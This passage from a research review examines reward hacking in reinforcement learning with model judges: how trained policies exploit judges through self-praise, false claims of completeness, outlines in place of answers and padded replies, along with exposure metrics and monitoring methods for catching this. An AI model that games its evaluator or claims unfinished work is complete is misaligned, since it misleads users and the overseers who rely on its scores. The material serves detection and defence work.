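| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating the real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real line, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The policy wrote overlong replies, repeated recent lines, asked needless questions, and put several alternative replies in brackets, which gave the judge more chances to find a match. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these behaviors, but the length-based reward introduced others. Reasoning improved the policy whose reward depended on the real lines but worsened the one trained on the judge's score, so the problem was the reward.

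All the tricks were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which Gandhi and colleagues had not used in training because of its cost. This is some reason to use a stronger judge, but the policy had trained only against the small judge, so it had never been rewarded for exploiting weaknesses specific to Claude. The other training runs described here also used open models as judges, so none tested what a policy learns when trained against a leading proprietary model.

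### Planting a known weakness

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses in advance, so it is hard to say when a policy started to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the weakness themselves. In their June 2026 testbed, the policy's reward is

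*r* = *J* + α*d*

where *J* is an ordinary judge's score and *d* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers set α at 0.5 in the main runs. They tracked *J* separately, so they could see when the reward kept rising without any improvement in the work.

The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers planted preferences for four features (particular words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format) on two tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which this began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature.

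| Task | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Tone of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features that tended to accompany poor answers. A feature common in good answers spreads at first along with them. Self-praise was held back for over 450 steps because early answers that contained it were usually worse, so a short trial run could miss it. This pattern comes from only six runs, and it is weaker between the two tasks than within them.

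The policy did not exploit the planted bonus in either of the two remaining runs, which rewarded a tone of blessing on the instructions task and a rigid format on the health task. The researchers suspect that such answers were too rare for the policy to find the bonus in the time available. A fixed test could have exposed either weakness at once, even though neither affected these runs. Fixed tests can thus raise false alarms as well as miss real weaknesses.

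Self-praise lowered performance the most once the policy learned it. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained with a planted bonus for self-praise scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% after training without any planted bonus and 31.7% before training. On HealthBench, the figures were 36.1%, 47.4% and 42.8%. The planted bonus was large, however. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 from the ordinary judge as success, and the bonus equaled the distance from zero to that threshold. The appeals in Hwang and colleagues' fixed solutions typically gained about a tenth of a point out of five. The pattern of onsets held when the researchers set the bonus, α, to 0.3 or 1.0, but even 0.3 is proportionally far larger than those gains.

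Wang, Hao and colleagues also had language-model agents search the training logs for the step where exploitation began. The agents saw the prompts, criteria, answers and total scores, but not the planted preference. The best agent compared early and late answers and searched the steps between, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read one step at a time, each missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

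### Which of these habits would work on people

Only Gandhi and colleagues had people judge the output of a policy trained against a model judge, and the tricks failed completely on those people. For the other habits, we inferred the entries in the last column of the table.

| Learned habit | How the researchers noticed | Likely effect on human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Empty opening phrases (Zhao and colleagues) | Very short answers and a rising KL divergence | Almost none, since there is visibly no answer |
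| Surplus brackets and tags (Ackermann and colleagues) | Accuracy fell while the judge's score rose | Little, and probably negative |
| Overlong, repetitive replies (Gandhi and colleagues) | Human comparisons and the probability of real lines | Negative: people always chose the real line |
| Self-praise (He and colleagues) | Seen in the answers early in the experiments | Possibly positive if brief, irritating if long |
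| False claims of completeness (Wang, Shi and colleagues) | A search for telltale phrases, then regrading | Possibly positive when the rater cannot check the work |
| Outlines in place of answers (Wang, Shi and colleagues) | A search for lists of instructions, then regrading | Some, if the rater only skims the text |

Some ways of exploiting a judge, such as empty openers and odd formatting, don't resemble persuasion. They make a policy useless, but anyone who reads a few of its answers will see the problem. The main harm is a wasted training run, and monitoring answer length would catch some of these exploits early.

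Self-praise and false claims of completeness are closer to influence activity among employees, who also gain by describing unfinished work as done. It is uncertain whether such claims would sway human raters, because Moon and colleagues tested the "correct code" comment only on models and no study here tested similar claims on people. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers when the supporting arguments became more consistent, but those arguments at least discussed the question. A rater with three minutes to judge a long technical answer may well trust a claim of completeness, though a rater who looked for the promised derivation would see that it was missing.

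These claims are therefore the more serious problem for an operator who replaces human raters. Users of the finished model will read them too, and may be no better able than the judge to check them.

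## Working out whether influence has fallen or moved

When a model judge replaces human raters, influence may move from old habits to new ones that are rewarded more, so counting the old habits that disappeared would not show whether influence had fallen. The developer needs a total over every cue that each evaluator rewards, and a model from the economics of incentives provides one.

### A model with four cues

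Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher paid according to test scores spends less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests miss. The model also covers activities that raise a measure without benefiting the employer, such as manipulating accounting figures, and trying to influence a rater is one such activity. The employee puts effort into each activity until the extra pay from doing more no longer outweighs the extra effort.

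Suppose that an evaluator adds *b* to the score for each unit of an irrelevant cue, and that the policy incurs a penalty of *cx*²/2 for producing *x* units. One more unit adds about *cx* to the penalty, so the policy stops at *x* = *b*/*c*, where that increase equals *b*. The cue then raises the policy's score by *bx* = *b*²/*c*. If the penalty for each cue is independent of the others, the total gain from influence is the sum of *b*²/*c* over all the cues.

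The table gives this calculation for human raters and a model judge. All the weights are invented, and every cue has a cost of *c* = 1. House style is the way the judge's own model family writes.

| Cue | Human raters' weight | Gain with human raters | Judge's weight | Gain with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Authority | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Length | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
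| House style | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.61 | | 0.42 |

In this example, influence falls by about a third and shifts toward house style, which produced no gain with human raters but accounts for 60% of the gain with the judge. A developer who tested only confidence and authority would see the gain drop from 0.52 to 0.08 and conclude that the replacement had nearly solved the problem.

Now suppose the weights stay the same but house style takes the policy a quarter as much effort as the other cues. The gain from house style rises from 0.25 to 1.00 and the judge's total rises to 1.17, almost twice the human total. Influence has risen, even though the judge is less sensitive than people to confidence and authority. The two totals are equal when house style takes about 0.57 times as much effort as the other cues.

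For a policy, the "cost" of using a cue comes partly from the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, rather than from effort. If the amount of a cue in the policy's answers is normally distributed with variance σ², moving its average by *x* adds *x*²/(2σ²) to the divergence. With a penalty weight of β, this gives *c* = β/σ². The penalty for increasing a cue is therefore smaller if the cue already varies a lot between answers. For house style, *c* would be a quarter as large as for the other cues if its standard deviation were twice theirs. The cost is also higher for cues that take up room in a short answer or displace content that the evaluator values.

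In the planted-weakness runs described earlier, Wang, Hao and colleagues found some support for a cost of this kind. They directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each of the four features that their judge rewarded. It succeeded in 100% of trials for particular words, 99% for a tone of blessing and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the rigid format. The rigid format was also the only feature whose use grew slowly once the policy had begun to exploit it. This is one slow run, so it illustrates the cost term but does not measure it.

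Because the weights are squared, one strong weakness matters more than several mild ones. A judge with a weight of 1 on one of four cues and 0 on the others gives a gain of 1, while a judge with a weight of 0.25 on each cue gives a gain of 0.25, even though their average persuadability is the same.

The table assumes that using one cue does not raise the cost of using another. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the opposite case, in which cost depends on total effort, so activities compete for it. A strict length limit could make a policy's cues compete in this way. With equal unit costs, the policy would then put everything into the cue with the largest weight, which is confidence for the human raters, and gain 0.36. If the developer trained those raters to ignore confidence, the policy would switch to authority and still gain 0.16. With independent costs, the same training would remove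 the 0.36 gained from confidence without moving any influence to the other cues.

### Measuring what a stronger panel rejects

A developer can seldom list every cue, so the weights in this model are hard to measure completely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues avoided the need for a list by measuring how much of the credit a policy gains during training would be refused by a panel of leading models.

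Qwen2.5-7B was trained in four runs on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. The judge was GPT-4o mini in two runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other two. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria, but its grades were not used in training. Any difference in credit therefore came from the judges.

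The study's main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and computed the share of them that all three panel models rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* / Σ *wN*

Here *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions per subject.

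| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions. On the separate HealthBench questions, the medical policy trained against GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept improving or held steady.

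An exploitation rate can rise because the policy receives more undeserved credit, or because it runs out of real improvements and undeserved credit makes up a larger share of new credit. A developer should therefore track the number of rejected credits as well as their share. GPT-4o mini produced about seven times as many rejected credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a model to sort 53,447 rejected credits by the kind of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge had credited a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts. In 34.6%, it had credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it had accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training, so the stronger judge reduced the amount of this kind of exploitation without changing its form.

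The panel is a better reference for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared all five models' verdicts with experts' on about 3,200 criteria per subject. GPT-OSS-120B and each panel model scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement (macro-F1), while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the 15 to 28% in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The three panel models could also share a bias.

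### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Consulting three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs only the policy. They put the criteria into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then measured how probable the policy found each answer with the criteria in its instructions and without them. The signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, is

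Δ = average of (ℓ without criteria − ℓ with criteria)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy comes to write, without being shown the criteria, the way it writes when it has them.

With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then stalled or reversed. With GPT-OSS-120B, Δ kept approaching zero until the end. Within each run, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop training early.

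Stopping at the signal's peak gained little in these experiments. Across the three sizes of policy on the medical questions, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The signal would help more in a run that deteriorates faster. It also depends on good criteria, because it measures how closely the policy's writing has come to follow them and would not detect a fault they leave out.

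### What strong judging missed

Such faults appeared even under the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained medical policy's answers with the starting model's. When given the criteria, the panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

| Quality, rated 1 to 7 without the criteria | Change after training against GPT-OSS-120B |
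|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The criteria may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. The trained policy's answers were 2.8 times as long as the starting model's and contained more claims, including more false ones. Even a judge that applied the criteria perfectly would have rewarded the policy for adding the content they listed, so the policy did not need to deceive the judge.

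Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe this outcome with a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. They argue that any evaluation scores fewer aspects of quality than a developer cares about, and that a policy with limited effort will neglect those it leaves out. For each aspect, they define a distortion index

*D* = λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ)

where *w* is how much the developer values the aspect, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how far the evaluation drives the policy's behavior, instead of the developer's real aims. An aspect that the evaluation ignores has an *r* of 0, and so the lowest possible index, 1 − λ.

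Wang and Huang propose computing the index before deployment to predict which aspects a policy will neglect. They offer no experiments, and their claim that a higher index means more effort holds only if the developer values the aspects equally and they are equally hard to improve. The index is still a useful check on a list of criteria. For example, conciseness had almost no weight in the medical criteria, and it fell the most.

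The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. When judging without criteria, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. Those instructions were reasonable, but they favour the starting model's shorter answers. No human raters repeated the comparison, and the researchers trained each policy only once. The stronger judge did reduce the damage, as overall quality fell more than twice as much in medicine and five times as much in science when policies were trained against the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini.

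### Predicting which weakness a policy finds first

The invented weights showed that a judge's weakness matters only in combination with what the policy can easily produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a similar idea in training. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of undeserved rewards it would earn at each step:

exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

Here *N* is the number of answers the policy writes per step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those answers.

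Suppose the starting policy produces one pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1 rewarded answers per step. Another pattern appears in 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 0.7. A test of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the more serious weakness, but the policy is rewarded for the first about nine times as often.

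The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered mathematics problems with known whole-number answers. Seven open judges, most of them small, compared its answers with the correct ones. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols, opening phrases with no work after them, and bare claims to be correct. The policy almost never wrote these by itself, so the team first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with a known share replaced by empty ones.

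The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the study's 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in six, and the policy's starting habits alone in two. Overall accuracy was also a poor predictor. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%, giving right and wrong answers equal weight), yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

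Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. The first pattern exploited had typically earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so the starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By the formula the researchers fitted to these runs, exploitation of the pattern with an exposure of 6.1 would start at about step 43. The other pattern would take about 410 steps, longer than the 300-step runs.

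### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation came from hard problems, which the starting policy solved in only one or two of eight attempts. The reason is that the learning algorithm compares the eight answers to each prompt, so a reward counts for more when few of the others earn one. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers, each accepted answer receives a learning signal of

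√(7(1 − *q*)/8*q*)

The signal is 1.87 at an acceptance rate of 20%, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.69 at 65%, which is typical of the easy ones. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore changes the policy much more on a problem the policy cannot solve. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. In one run, the judge accepted the pattern with the highest exposure 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for ordinary answers, and the pattern never spread. An operator can correct for this by subtracting *q*₀, the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers, from the false positive rate (FPR).

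The same logic should apply to a persuasive paragraph. But Lyu and colleagues did not test persuasive text, and their patterns would not fool a person who read the answer.

### What happens when a developer blocks one pattern

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern, and in all four the policy exploited a different pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and a different pattern took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. The researchers had recorded predictions before training, based on exposure, and correctly predicted the pattern in three of the four runs.

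This is the closest experimental evidence of influence moving, although the only change to the evaluator was one added rule. It resembles the case in which cues compete, because an answer made up entirely of one empty pattern has no room for another. Several persuasive cues can appear in the same answer, so blocking one might leave the others unchanged instead of making them more common.

The exploited pattern also changed while the judge stayed the same. In six runs, including some with only two planted patterns, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most answers use the first pattern, they earn about the same reward, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still spread. Exposure before training therefore predicts the first weakness a policy exploits, while the judge's false-positive rate better predicts the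 next one. A developer who identifies one exploit cannot assume that it will remain the main one.

### How far the exposure results apply

The experiments needed planted patterns, which also limits what they can show. Before fine-tuning, 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the total exposure would have been below 0.03. None of the three unseeded control runs led to exploitation. In the main runs, planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, much more than a developer would expect to find by accident.

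In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues made the test more realistic by planting only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed either with the judge's false-positive rate or with the policy's habits. In all six runs, exposure correctly identified the pattern that the policy exploited first. But the evidence comes from one small policy, one kind of task and patterns the researchers already knew about.

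The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Lower exposures are not necessarily safe, because this threshold depends on the length of the run. If exploitation begins after some hundreds of rewards, a pattern with an exposure of 0.7 would be rewarded about 2,100 times over 3,000 steps. This extrapolates well beyond the experiments, but it suggests recalculating exposure for the planned number of steps.

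The newer judges in the study were harder to fool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one pattern 84.7% of the time and the others almost never. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern more than 1.5% of the time, and the researchers did not train against it because they expected no exploitation.

### An audit before training

An operator can estimate exposure before choosing a judge. The paired tests described earlier give the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers with and without each cue. The operator also samples answers from the starting policy and counts how often each cue appears. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each set of problems, about 5% of what one of their runs produced. A cue that never appears in a sample that size probably has a rate below 0.075%, which at 256 answers per step means an exposure of at most 0.19.

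The sample should include many prompts that the policy usually fails, because the pressure to exploit the judge is greatest on those prompts. It should also come from the exact model that will enter reinforcement learning, because earlier fine-tuning can change how often a cue appears. If the judge gives partial credit, the average number of points a cue adds to wrong answers can be used instead of the acceptance rate. Nobody has tested whether exposure calculated this way predicts persuasion. The audit tests only known cues, so it cannot replace checks during training.

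### Scoring checkpoints with judges outside training

Every 20 to 25 training steps, the operator can have the policy answer a fixed set of questions outside the training data, and score the answers with both the training judge and a stronger model from another developer. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), training Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside judge. On hard medical questions, both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%.

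The gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 points, but the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from the size of a gap. One judge may be stricter than the other, which would separate the curves by a constant amount but could not make one fall while the other rises. Curves moving in opposite directions are therefore a better sign of exploitation, although an outside judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce a false alarm.

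Scoring every training answer with Claude would have cost about 20 times as much as using GPT-4o mini, so the researchers reserved it for these checks. They also tried ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. On the science questions, this raised the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to about 57%. The policy trained without this change had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping when Claude's scores peaked would have helped more than changing the reward and continuing to train.

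The outside judge should score each checkpoint both with the criteria and without them, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two scores could point in opposite directions. Some model judges will also miss an exploit because they reward it too. Wang, Hao and colleagues rewarded a policy for self-praise on the instruction task, and it got much worse at following instructions. But it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test that a model grades, against 8.5 for the policy trained without the planted bonus, so an operator relying on that test would have chosen the worse policy.

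### Rechecking a sample with people

Human raters can catch mistakes that model judges share, but only if they can tell when an answer is wrong. The hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment often could not. A recheck needs questions with known answers and raters who have time to read the source material and follow the argument. On open-ended questions, specialists can instead check the individual claims in a sample of answers.

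To find out whether influence has fallen or moved, the operator also needs a policy trained from the same starting model on human ratings. The judge and ordinary timed raters then score both policies' wrong answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The invented weights illustrate what this comparison would reveal. Each entry is the score a policy gains from cues alone, assuming house style takes a quarter as much effort as each of the other cues.

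| Policy trained on | Gain with human raters | Gain with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| The judge's scores | 0.29 | 1.17 |

In this example, the policy trained on the judge's scores gains less than half as much from people as the other policy does, so it would expose its users to less persuasion. But it gains much more from its own evaluator, so a larger part of its reward is unrelated to quality. A developer who tested only with people would conclude that influence had fallen, and one who tested only with the judge would conclude that it had risen.

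In a real test, the operator would measure how much each evaluator's false-positive rate changes from the starting model to each trained policy. Only questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after training should count, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The raters with more time can check the same answers for invented evidence, missing steps and claims of completeness that the answers do not support.

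Small samples will not settle whether influence has fallen or moved. By our calculation, a test that compares two separate sets of wrong answers needs about 290 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions for both policies can reduce that number. A policy that is right 80% of the time would have to answer about 1,450 questions to supply 290 wrong answers. Hard questions would supply them with fewer attempts, and exploitation is also most likely to begin on those questions.
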